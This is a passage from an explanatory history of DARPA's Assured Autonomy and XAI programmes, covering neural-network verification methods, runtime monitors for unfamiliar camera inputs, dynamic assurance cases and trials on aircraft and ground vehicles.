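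According to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), the programme had $15.7 million in fiscal year 2018 and $17.5 million in 2019. DARPA requested $25.6 million for 2020, about a sixth of its request for the group of AI projects that included Assured Autonomy. Teams would test their methods on several vehicles in 2020.

### Who did the work

The Air Force Research Laboratory, which handled the contracts, received 34 offers, according to HigherGov's contract record *FA875018C0089*. In April 2018 it awarded Vanderbilt University a $7.2 million contract, which later extensions raised to $9.9 million. The following month HRL Laboratories, a research company in California, won a contract initially worth $10.0 million, according to HigherGov's *FA875018C0092*. The HRL contract covered all three kinds of method, from evidence at design time to assurance cases that a computer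 updates during operation.

Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* lists Gabor Karsai as project leader, with four co-investigators, including Xenofon Koutsoukos, who had co-written the 2013 Air Force study of runtime assurance. The team summarized the problem as needing to know that a system is safe when its training data cannot cover every situation. It built tools to model a vehicle, train its learned parts and assemble the assurance case.

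Galois, which had written much of the quadcopter software for HACMS, led a team with Purdue, Rice, Oregon State and the University of Texas at Austin. Galois' *Providing Safety and Verification for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes the team's plan to train networks to be provably correct, test them by combining concrete inputs with symbolic reasoning, and monitor them in operation. The monitors used Copilot, a language Galois had created with NASA.

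SRI's *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)* lists the research institute's share as $2.02 million and names its researcher Susmit Jha, whose interests include formal methods, machine learning and dynamical systems. SAIL (2018), a research group at Imperial College London, announced its own grant in March 2018.

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes three partnerships between the teams and the organisations that supplied the vehicles. Collins Aerospace, SGT and the University of California, Berkeley, worked with Boeing on an aircraft. HRL worked with an Army research centre on a ground vehicle, and Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater one. DARPA had expected to use only two vehicles.

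The programme's money went largely to people who already worked on verified software or control, some of whom had taken part in the earlier defence research. This is unsurprising, since the call asked for formal verification and runtime monitors by name. But these researchers had no mature method for proving things about neural networks, because that field was very young in 2017.

### Checking every input at once

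To verify a neural network is to show that its output stays within bounds for every input in a region. If N is the network, X the region of inputs and Y the set of acceptable outputs, the question is whether

N(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X

Verification programs usually search for a counterexample, an x in the region whose output is unacceptable. The property is false if the program finds one and true if it proves that none exists. The program can also run out of time before it establishes either.

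Neural networks are hard to verify because of the way they are built. A network is a series of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the results, and passes the total through an activation function. The most common activation function in 2017 was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Its graph is two straight lines that meet in a corner at 0. Without these corners, the whole network would be a single linear formula, and a verifier could find its largest value over a box of inputs almost instantly.

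Consider a network with one input, two units and one output:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

When x is positive, the first unit returns x and the second returns 0. When x is negative, the first returns 0 and the second returns −x. The output y is therefore the absolute value of x, and its largest value is 1. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

The method that needs the least computation, interval bounds, calculates a range for each unit separately. Each unit's input lies between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges gives a y between 0 and 2, and the proof fails because 2 is more than 1.5. The method ignores that both units depend on the same x and that their outputs can never both be 1.

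Splitting the problem into two cases recovers that fact. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit returns 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit returns 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which proves the claim.

A sharper method can sometimes avoid the split. For inputs between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends of the range. Likewise, ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. These lines still contain x, so adding them cancels it:

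(x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

This gives the exact maximum without splitting into cases. But the lines don't always give an exact bound. Suppose two units both compute ReLU(x) and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a verifier that bounds each unit separately has to allow the first to be as high as its upper line while the second is as low as its true value. At x = 0 those are ½ and 0, so the best provable bound is ½. To prove that the result never exceeds 0.25, the verifier would have to split into cases again.

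### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Each unit that could be on either side of its corner doubles the number of possible cases, so with n such units a verifier may face 2ⁿ cases. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reported that earlier specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Other methods considered only regions so small that no unit changed sides, or verified an approximation.

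Katz and colleagues at Stanford did not remove the 2ⁿ, and they proved that the problem is NP-complete even for simple properties. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, since it takes only one run of the network. Finding one, or showing that none exists, is as hard as many famous problems for which nobody has a method that is fast in every case. This is because ReLUs can act as logic gates. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, and 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) is 1 when at least one of them is. A network can therefore encode a logical puzzle so that its output can reach 1 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

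Their program, Reluplex, tries to avoid most of the cases in practice. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities, which is unrelated to Sha's Simplex architecture. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes the central idea as delaying the split of units into their two cases for as long as possible. Reluplex gives every unit two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first allows their values to be inconsistent. It then repairs the inconsistencies one by one, and splits a unit only if the repairs keep failing.

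For example, to test the claim that y is at most 1.5 in the two-unit network, the program looks for an input that makes y at least 1.5. It might start with x = 0 and outputs of 1 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5 but do not match the units' inputs. It can fix the first unit by moving x to 1. The second unit's input is then −1, so its output should be 0 instead of 0.5, and correcting that lowers y to 1. Raising the first output to compensate would require x to be more than 1, which is outside the region.

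The program then splits the second unit. If that unit is active, x cannot be positive, so the first unit returns 0 and y is at most 1. If it is inactive, x cannot be negative, so y equals x and is also at most 1. Neither case allows y to be 1.5, so the claim is proved. Splitting one unit determined the state of the other, so the program checked two cases instead of four. On larger networks, Katz and colleagues found that they could ignore or discard many units in this way, which cut the search by a factor of ten or more.

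Reluplex was tested on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, made up of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Each network receives the speed and course of its own aircraft and of an intruder, then advises either that the aircraft is clear of conflict and can hold its course, or that it should turn. Reluplex proved, for example, that networks always give the all-clear when the intruder is far enough away, and never give it when the intruder is close and on a collision course. For some inputs, it also proved that small disturbances could not change the advice.

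These networks were ten times larger than any that earlier methods had verified, but they were unusually well suited to proof. Their inputs are a few physical quantities, so an engineer can write "close and on a collision course" as a set of inequalities. Engineers have no such description for image classifiers, so verifiers usually prove robustness instead. They start from one picture and show that changing every pixel by up to a small amount cannot change the answer. This guarantee is precise but covers only pictures within that range of the original. If the network misclassified the original, the proof shows that it misclassifies all of those pictures too.

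### A network that steers

The Reluplex paper appeared in February 2017, six months before Neema's briefing, but his table still gave "N/A" as the current scale of verification for learning-enabled components. That entry is compatible with the paper because the programme's targets concerned whole vehicles. A proof that a network gives sensible advice at each moment does not show that the aircraft will avoid the intruder, which also depends on how the aircraft responds, where it is a second later, and what the network advises then.

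Reachability analysis follows this loop, starting with the set of states the machine might be in. The verifier calculates every command the network could give from those states, then uses the equations of motion to find every state that could come next. It repeats this for each step and checks whether any of these states is unsafe.

Take a car that measures its distance d from a wall once a second, and suppose a tiny network sets its speed for the next second, in metres per second, as ReLU(0.5d − 1). At 10 metres it drives at 4 metres per second, and as it gets closer it slows down, so that it never comes nearer than 2 metres. The car starts between 10 and 12 metres away. Interval bounds, applied to the speed and the distance separately, give a very different picture from the truth:

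| Time | True range of distances | Range from interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 to 12 m | 10 to 12 m |
| 1 second | 6 to 7 m | 5 to 8 m |
| 2 seconds | 4 to 4.5 m | 2 to 6.5 m |
| 3 seconds | 3 to 3.25 m | −0.25 to 6.5 m |

After three seconds, the calculated range includes a collision that cannot happen. The method pairs the fastest speed, which the network chooses at 12 metres, with a car that started at 10 metres. Each step then begins from a range that is already too wide, so the errors compound. An engineer who had only the right-hand column could not tell that the alarm was false.

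Keeping the formula in terms of d solves this example, because the next distance is d − (0.5d − 1), or 0.5d + 1, which gives exact ranges. A network with thousands of corners has no single formula like that. A verifier can approximate the network with a straight line and a margin for error, but the margin grows with every step, and a controller that acts ten times a second takes 600 steps in a minute.

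The other remedy is to divide the starting region into smaller pieces and analyse each one. Splitting the starting distances into four takes four times as much computation. For a system with ten dimensions, splitting each dimension into four makes about a million pieces, which is why Assured Autonomy's target of raising the number of dimensions from 10 to 100 was so ambitious.

The loop is even harder to verify when the network's input comes from a camera. In the car example, the network receives the distance itself. If it received a picture, the verifier would need a mathematical description of every picture the camera could take from 10 metres away, in any light or weather. An engineer can prove what the network does with a set of pictures, but must still show that the set contains the pictures the camera will take.

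### How large a network can be

Researchers have compared their verification programs in an annual competition since 2020. One of the organisers, Taylor Johnson, was an investigator on Vanderbilt's Assured Autonomy contract. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A program scores 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The tests in each benchmark may take at most six hours in total, on a rented computer with at most one graphics processor.

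The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the methods from the two-unit example. It passes straight-line bounds through the network, adjusts the lines to tighten the bounds as much as it can, and splits units into cases only where the bounds are still too loose. Its developers, led from the University of Illinois, run these calculations on graphics processors and have extended them from ReLUs to other activation functions and to transformers, the design behind language models. Vanderbilt's entry, NNV, came fifth.

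The networks in the competition vary widely in size. The ACAS Xu networks, still included nine years after Reluplex, have about 13,000 adjustable numbers, or parameters, each. At the other end, VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has about 138 million. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, which depends more on how many units the chosen region leaves undecided. If only a few pixels can change, most of a large network's units may stay on one side of their corners and need no splitting. A small network with a wide input region can be much harder.

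Language models are far larger than either. Kimi K2, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 75 million times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need 500 gigabytes of memory. The largest graphics processor in the competition has 24 gigabytes, so a verifier running on it could not load the model. Ladner and colleagues describe verification as an open problem even for networks of the competition's size.

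Their 2026 rules also address a weakness in the proofs. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Earlier competitions allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that slightly broke the specification's limits. As a result, one program could prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it, and both could count as correct.

In 2026 the organisers checked each counterexample against the original limits, using one fixed version of the software that runs the networks. A counterexample whose outputs missed the limits by no more than 0.0001 still earned points, but could not overturn another program's proof. The organisers acknowledge this is a compromise, because rounding in the reference software can decide a borderline case. Regehr's compiler bugs similarly came from a gap between the mathematical model and the machine that runs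 the code.

The range of properties that verifiers can express has also grown. Until 2026, the competition's standard specification language could not describe properties that involve running the same network twice. For example, an engineer might want to prove that, other things being equal, a closer intruder never produces a less cautious warning. This property compares the network's outputs for two inputs, so a limit on one output cannot express it. The new version can describe such properties.

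Even if a chatbot's network were small enough for a proof, it would be hard to choose the region of inputs that the proof should cover. For an image, an engineer can include every version in which the pixels are slightly brighter. Words have no such scale, and changing one word in a request can reverse its meaning. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-word requests, so a proof about one request and its closest variants covers almost none of them.

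## From 2018: runtime monitors, safety arguments and vehicle trials

A proof about one image and its near neighbours covers almost none of what a camera on a moving vehicle will see, so the Assured Autonomy teams needed other ways to keep the vehicle safe. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the problem in aviation, where engineers have to show that software does what its requirements specify and nothing else. They could not yet show this for a learned component with either the usual tests or formal methods. Darren Cofer, who had worked on HACMS, joined Assured Autonomy with a team from Collins Aerospace. The team accepted that a network might behave unexpectedly and tried to keep the aircraft safe when it did.

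### Detecting unfamiliar pictures

A neural network gives an answer for any picture, even one unlike anything in its training data. Engineers call such a picture out-of-distribution. One remedy is a monitor that checks incoming pictures and raises an alarm when they differ too much from the training data.

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes such a monitor, built at Vanderbilt and tested on a simulated car that had to brake for a stopped vehicle about 100 metres ahead. One network estimated the distance from camera pictures, and a second learned component worked the brakes. The simulator's rain setting ran from 0 to 100 and changed only the pictures, not the road or the brakes. The training pictures used settings from 0 to 20, and on pictures like those the distance estimate was wrong by about half a metre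 on average. In one drive with heavier rain, the error reached almost 11 metres and the car hit the stopped vehicle.

The monitor works in four steps:

1. Engineers train another network on the same 8,160 pictures to give any picture a strangeness score. In one version it compresses the picture, redraws it and measures how far the copy is from the original. A network that has practised only on light rain redraws heavy rain badly.
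2. They run this network on 2,040 new pictures from the same light-rain conditions and store the scores. This is the calibration set.
3. When the car is driving, the monitor scores each new picture and works out what fraction of the calibration pictures scored at least as high. This fraction is the p-value.
4. If the p-value is below a chosen threshold, the monitor treats the picture as unfamiliar.

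With a threshold of 1 per cent, the monitor flags a picture when no more than 20 of the 2,040 calibration pictures look at least as strange. The method is a form of conformal prediction, which is appealing because the threshold sets the false alarm rate. If a new picture comes from the same conditions as the calibration pictures, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in their ranking by strangeness, so the monitor flags it about 1 per cent of the time. This holds regardless of how the network works or how well the score measures strangeness.

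But a scorer that gave random scores would have the same false alarm rate, and it would flag only 1 per cent of the pictures from a storm. The guarantee covers false alarms, so only experiments can show how many unfamiliar pictures the monitor misses.

Even a 1 per cent false alarm rate is far too high for a moving vehicle. A camera that takes 10 pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, so the monitor would raise about 360 false alarms an hour. To get below one an hour, the threshold would have to be lower than 1 in 36,000, and 2,040 calibration pictures are too few to set one that low. A monitor that flagged only pictures stranger than all 2,040 would still raise about 18 false alarms an hour.

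Cai and Koutsoukos therefore combined several p-values before raising an alarm. Their method resembles a gambler who bets that the pictures are unfamiliar. Each p-value p multiplies the gambler's money by

εp^(ε−1)

where ε, a number between 0 and 1, sets how the bet pays. With ε at 0.5, a p-value of 0.5 multiplies the money by 0.71 and a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5. After ten p-values of 0.5, a stake of £1 has shrunk to 3 pence. After ten of 0.01 it has grown to nearly £10 million. When the pictures are familiar the game is fair, and the gambler neither gains nor loses on average, so large winnings are evidence that the pictures have changed. The monitor averages the winnings over every value of ε, which saves anyone from having to pick one. When the car passed a speed limit sign that the network redrew badly, the p-values fell for a moment, then the sign went by and the winnings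 dropped back.

They ran 200 simulated drives, 108 in light rain and 92 in which the rain grew heavier than in training. Depending on the settings, the monitor raised zero to two false alarms in the light-rain drives, and it missed none of the 92 with heavier rain. It took 12 to 21 frames on average to react, or roughly 0.6 to 1 second, during which a car at 97 kilometres an hour covers 16 to 28 metres.

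These results are weaker evidence on false alarms than they look. The one ordinary drive that Cai and Koutsoukos describe in detail lasted seven seconds. If the others were similar, the 108 drives add up to about 13 minutes, and a monitor with no false alarms in 13 minutes could still average as many as 14 an hour (at 95 per cent confidence). Cai and Koutsoukos also chose the alarm settings by searching for ones with a short delay, and do not mention using separate drives for the search. The slowest version took 75 milliseconds per picture, but a new picture arrived every 50 milliseconds.

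The statistics also assume that the order of the pictures does not matter, but successive video frames break this assumption because each looks like the one before. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledged this. One version of their monitor avoids the problem by drawing several copies of a single frame and scoring those. The other uses a short run of frames, which they justified by arguing that the camera records so quickly relative to the car's movement that neighbouring frames differ mostly by noise.

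In a second experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos painted black lines on a simulated road to make a self-driving network steer off course. The monitor raised an alarm in all 105 drives, but the car crashed in only 69. In the other 36, the car got through despite the unfamiliar images. They left the question of how to tell the two cases apart for later research.

The NSF funded this work with DARPA and the Air Force, three years before the NSF's own call on safe learning systems. As with the Simplex architecture, the NSF, a civilian funder, was already supporting the same researchers.

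### An assurance case that changes during the mission

If the monitor on a taxiing aircraft reports that the runway looks unfamiliar, the aircraft could stop, but it may be in the correct position. Neema had asked for assurance cases in which a change like this lowers confidence by a definite amount. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) worked out how to do that in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*. They worked at SGT, by then part of the contractor KBR, and their example was an aircraft with a camera on its wing. A network with more than two million parameters estimated the aircraft's distance and angle from the centreline, and an ordinary controller steered it.

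They divided the assurance case into a written argument for people to read and a number for software to read. The argument changes only between missions. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) held that an argument that needs changing after operation was invalid to begin with. The number is the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline, and software recalculates it as the aircraft moves.

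The calculation uses a simple statistical model that divides the runway into nine strips, seven of them within 2 metres of the centreline, and estimates the probability that the aircraft is in each. The model takes into account the picture, the network's estimates of position and angle, and whether a monitor flags the picture as unfamiliar. It also forecasts the next two seconds, which is about how long the aircraft would take to run off the side of the runway after crossing the 2-metre line.

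In one simulated run, the probabilities for the seven inner strips added up to about 95 per cent, so the aircraft could continue. If glare made the picture unfamiliar, the model would give it less weight and spread the probability over more strips. Once the chance of being outside the limit reaches 30 per cent, the claim that the aircraft is safely on course no longer holds, and the software can order it to slow down or stop. Asaadi and colleagues and their industrial partners chose 30 per cent by engineering judgement, because a lower figure would have stopped the aircraft too often.

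They then compared the model with the network's own estimates, using simulated conditions that neither had met in development:

| Network learned from | Test conditions | Violations that the network's estimate caught | Violations that the model caught | Acceptable positions that the model wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoons, clear and overcast | Clear, 7:30 am | 95% | 100% | 0% |
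| Clear weather | Clear, 11:45 am | 20% | 80% | 2% |
| Clear weather | Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1% | 99% | 20% |

A violation means that the aircraft was actually more than 2 metres off. Under an overcast sky, the network trained in clear weather placed the aircraft within the limit in 99% of violations. The model caught nearly all of these cases, but it also rejected a fifth of the positions that were fine. DARPA later complained that fallbacks interrupted missions too often, and a rejection rate like this one helps explain how that happens.

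One objection is that the number describes the model, which could be wrong about the aircraft. Asaadi and colleagues replied that their model was simple enough for people to inspect and perhaps verify formally, and that on data unlike its own it spreads its probability evenly instead of settling on a wrong position. They called themselves "cautiously optimistic" and conceded that their tests were not exhaustive. They also postponed the question of whether the software that ran the model was reliable.

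Galois' *Assured Learning* describes a similar plan, in which software reassesses the level of assurance when a design assumption fails, then either informs the user or changes its own behaviour.

The grounds for confidence can also weaken over months. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes an airport that wants aircraft off the runway sooner. In good weather, it lets them stray a little further from the centreline before the software intervenes. Nothing goes wrong, so the looser limit comes to seem safe, and the airport relaxes something else. Denney and Pai compare this to keeping up with traffic that is over the speed limit. If the target is one aircraft veering off the runway per million taxi operations, accidents are too rare to serve as a warning. Denney and Pai propose counting smaller failures, such as times when the software should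 have disengaged the network but did not, and recalculating the risk from those. NASA funded this later work.

### Trials in the air, on land and under water

The first phase of the programme ended with trials on three kinds of vehicle, which DARPA described in January 2020. The organisations that supplied the vehicles led the evaluations.

| Vehicle | Task | Learned component | Assurance method | Baseline | Reported result |
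|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing test aircraft, with a simulator | Follow the centreline and avoid obstacles while taxiing | Network that finds the centreline in camera pictures | Search for failures at design time, monitors and a safe response in operation | None given | Steered around an obstacle, and stopped when something obscured the camera |
| Army off-road vehicle, a Polaris MRZR | Follow a planned path around obstacles | Classifier that sorts laser readings into ground and not ground | Computer-checked proofs about a mathematical model, and a monitor for departures from the model | An unnamed system | "Significant" improvement |
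| Northrop Grumman underwater vehicle | Inspect a structure on the seabed without a map | Perception and control | Vanderbilt's tools for design, training and verification | Detailed instructions and several missions | One mission, with less time and energy |

DARPA did not report error rates, the number of runs or the size of any improvement. Its account is therefore good evidence that the tools could work aboard real vehicles, but it gives very little evidence of how much safer the tools made those vehicles. Neema said that important work remained before anyone could deploy the technology.

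Cofer reported that his team estimated the aircraft's position in three ways that did not involve the network: from GPS, motion sensors, and conventional software that looks for the painted line. One program chose the estimate with the highest confidence. Another allowed normal speed, ordered the aircraft to slow down, or halted it. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, so the aircraft makes fewer needless stops.

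To test the design, researchers deliberately installed poorly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images of the runway and used to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and used to steer at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

The approach requires a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network, and Cofer also questions in his slides whether engineers can always build them. Engineers can do this for centreline tracking, because GPS can locate the aircraft without a camera. Checking whether a network had overlooked a person on the runway would be harder, because GPS does not give the person's location.

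### What the taxiing network got wrong

The most informative results about the taxiing network come from *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020), by researchers at Berkeley and Boeing. They tested an early version of the network in a flight simulator with VerifAI, a toolkit that searches for conditions in which a system breaks its specification. Boeing supplied the network but did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it was trained on.

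The specifications limited how far the aircraft could stray from the runway centreline, and nobody specified what it meant for the network to see the runway. Boeing set the limit at 1.5 metres. Asaadi and colleagues used 2 metres, which their industrial partners had based on the views of professional pilots. Either limit is easy to check in a simulator, where the aircraft's true position is available. On a real runway, something other than the network has to supply that position, so the specification is only as useful as that source.

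The Berkeley group started the aircraft up to 8 metres off the line and at up to 30 degrees to it, at different times of day and in different weather. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the line in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. It did so in 55.2 per cent of about 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1 per cent.

To explain the failures, the researchers looked for patterns. The system did badly in dim early light and where another runway crossed the first and interrupted the painted lines. It also did badly on clear afternoons, which was puzzling because it worked well at noon, when the light was brightest. The researchers then noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture soon after midday. When they switched shadows off in the simulator, the erratic afternoon results disappeared. To find out whether the network or the steering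 was at fault, they repeated the failed runs with the true position in place of the network's estimate, and every run succeeded.

They retrained the network on pictures from a wider range of conditions:

| Network | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
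| Retrained with extra pictures of the trouble spots | 86% | 0.5% |

The last network did better at the crossing, although it still strayed by several metres there, and it did worse on most of the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the researchers further trained the network that had scored 82 per cent, adding pictures of the crossing, and its score fell to 73 per cent. Engineers who fix a fault in ordinary software can usually see what else the change affects, but fixing one weakness in a network can create others that only new tests will show.

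Fremont and colleagues wrote that a 14 per cent failure rate was clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system. They noted that the network was a prototype not meant for deployment, and that they had done only one cycle of testing and retraining. They expected more data or a different design to help.

All of these figures describe an aircraft in a simulator, which has its own quirks. For instance, it seemed to draw no rain until the rain setting reached about 25 per cent. HRL's monitor on the Army vehicle addressed the gap between model and reality most directly, because it measured how far the real vehicle departed from the mathematical model used in the proofs. It can show when a proof no longer applies, but the vehicle then still needs a safe action to take.

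### Collision avoidance in flight

In the second phase, Boeing and Collins moved on to keeping aircraft apart in the air. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) trained a network by trial and error to steer around another aircraft and return to its route. It practised for the equivalent of three years in a simplified two-dimensional simulation. The researchers limited turns in the simulation to 3 degrees a second, below the 5 that the real aircraft, a Cessna Caravan, could manage. They did this so that the Caravan would be able to fly any route the network found.

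The network succeeded in 98 per cent of more than 10,000 random encounters. Most failures occurred when the two aircraft started too close together. Osipychev and colleagues considered 2 per cent a relatively high failure rate and wrote that the network needed an additional safety layer. They had also assumed that there was only one other aircraft, that it did not react, and that the network had its exact position.

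The network produced a list of 20 points for the autopilot to fly through instead of moving the controls itself. This made the safety layer easier to build, because other software could inspect the points first. Sha's sorting example is similar, in that a simple program checks an answer proposed by a complicated one. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, described checking software that predicted where both aircraft would go, compared the network's route with one from a conventional planner, and selected between them. The team tested it with a deliberately defective network and with a moving storm to avoid. Boeing demonstrated the learned system in a real aircraft in 2021, near Moses Lake in Washington state. At an avionics conference in 2022, Cofer, Osipychev and others reported a flight test with runtime assurance, in a paper that *Searching for Optimal Runtime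 Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites.

Formal verification was also more useful on this network, which takes eight numbers as input, whereas the taxiing network takes an image. Collins analysed it with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. The network always correctly turned away from an aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum allowed distance. This behaviour was unintended, and it could not have been inferred from a 98 per cent success rate over random encounters.

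By May 2022, the Pentagon's testing office listed William Martin as the project's lead instead of Neema. DARPA does not appear to have published a final evaluation against the targets Neema had shown bidders. The closest is the short assessment in its call for ANSR, the successor programme.

### What outlived the programme

The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal still presents the programme's tools as ones that companies as well as the military could use. Vanderbilt University added a small robot that moves much like an underwater vehicle, and whose software includes several learned components, so that others could try the methods without one. Researchers elsewhere adopted the taxiing problem. *VeriX* (2022), a paper on explaining networks' outputs, uses its own version, in which the network's estimates were wrong by 0.82 metres on average, more than half the deviation Boeing allowed for the whole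 aircraft.

By 2023 Cofer considered several methods ready for engineers to use, including Marabou, Vanderbilt's NNV, monitors for unfamiliar inputs and the runtime assurance design. He thought aviation could begin to approve networks whose failure would do little harm, and small networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs. Networks that interpret images, such as the camera networks in the programme's first trials, could not yet meet the objectives for the most critical uses.

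The researchers found other sponsors, mostly in aviation and defence. Collins wrote a report on formal methods for machine learning with the European aviation regulator and joined ANSR. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing demonstrated automated taxiing in a project with the same regulator. NASA brought Boeing, Collins and several universities together for the *2022 Autonomy Verification & Validation Workshop*, with Kerianne Hobbs, lead author of the Air Force tutorial on runtime assurance, as an adviser. ASTM F3269, the industry standard that Cofer's taxiing design followed, is going through a second revision. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, one of whom works for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describe the revision. Cofer had hoped the standard would let manufacturers improve a learned component without recertifying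 the whole aircraft.

Later work has applied runtime assurance to other machines. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) used drones in place of spacecraft, with networks trained to inspect another craft. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) continues the research on unfamiliar conditions and cites several conformal methods. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) tells testers to evaluate autonomous systems repeatedly as their capabilities grow, which is close to what Neema meant by continual assurance.

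Companies are also building commercial versions. Shield AI (2025), which makes autonomy software for military aircraft, reported placing a runtime assurance layer between that software and the flight controls. In June 2025 the company flew a ground collision avoidance system of this kind on a small Cessna. The only evidence for how well the system worked is the company's own account.

The F-16's collision avoidance system showed why engineers wanted a simple, trusted program to take over in an emergency. *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper from a concept project for Turkish Aerospace's Hürjet jet trainer, uses a learned controller in this role, although Sha had wanted to keep this one part simple enough to verify.

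## 2016 to 2024: defence programmes on explanation, attack and measurement

The Assured Autonomy teams mostly tried to contain a trained network, using monitors and a simpler program that could take over. Other defence programmes worked on the network itself. DARPA paid researchers to make models explain their decisions, to protect them against deliberate deception and, later, to establish in advance what they can do. IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, paid for ways to find sabotage hidden inside a model. These programmes relied more on machine learning researchers, psychologists and security specialists than on control engineers. The earliest of them predates Assured Autonomy, as DARPA briefed bidders on explanation in August 2016, 11 months before Neema's briefing.

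### Do explanations help people?

DARPA's Explainable AI programme, or XAI, began with a problem facing intelligence analysts. Software picks out important items from large collections of images and video, and analysts must decide whether to report them without knowing how the software chose them. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, define explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a user, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. Knowing how a system will behave is close to what engineers mean by assurance, but in XAI the user needs that knowledge.

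*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), DARPA's briefing for bidders, listed the psychology of explanation as a separate technical area from building explainable systems. DARPA hired 11 teams to build the systems and one, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, to study the psychology. That team reviewed research in psychology and the philosophy of science to find out what makes an explanation good.

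DARPA saw three ways to make a model explainable. A developer can train a neural network to use features that people would recognise, or choose a kind of model with a more readable structure, such as a list of rules. The developer can also leave the model unchanged and observe how its output responds to changes in the input. Suppose a classifier is 93 per cent confident that a photograph shows a cat. If its confidence drops to 40 per cent when the developer covers the ears, but only to 92 per cent when the developer covers the sofa, the developer can cite the ears as a reason for the classification.

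According to Gunning and Aha, only experiments on people can show whether an explanation works. The Naval Research Laboratory, which evaluated the programme, gave the teams a template with four conditions. In three of them, people did a task using the explainable system with no explanations, with an explanation for every decision, or with some explanations removed, which could show which ones mattered. In the fourth, the control, they used a conventional system that could not explain its decisions. Without the control, a team might miss that its explainable model was less accurate than a conventional one, and that the explanations were only making up the difference.

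Turek reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that about 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. About 10,800 did the experiments on their own, for instance on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and researchers guided the other 1,900. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases.

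Turek does not say how large these effects were, so the findings are better evidence of when explanations help than of how much they help. They also show why the programme measured more than user satisfaction. If a system gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 80 are right, a user who always follows them gets 80 right. If explanations help the user catch 8 of the 20 mistakes but also lead the user to reject 3 good recommendations, the user gets 85 right. If explanations only make the system more convincing, the user still gets 80 right and is less likely to notice the mistakes.

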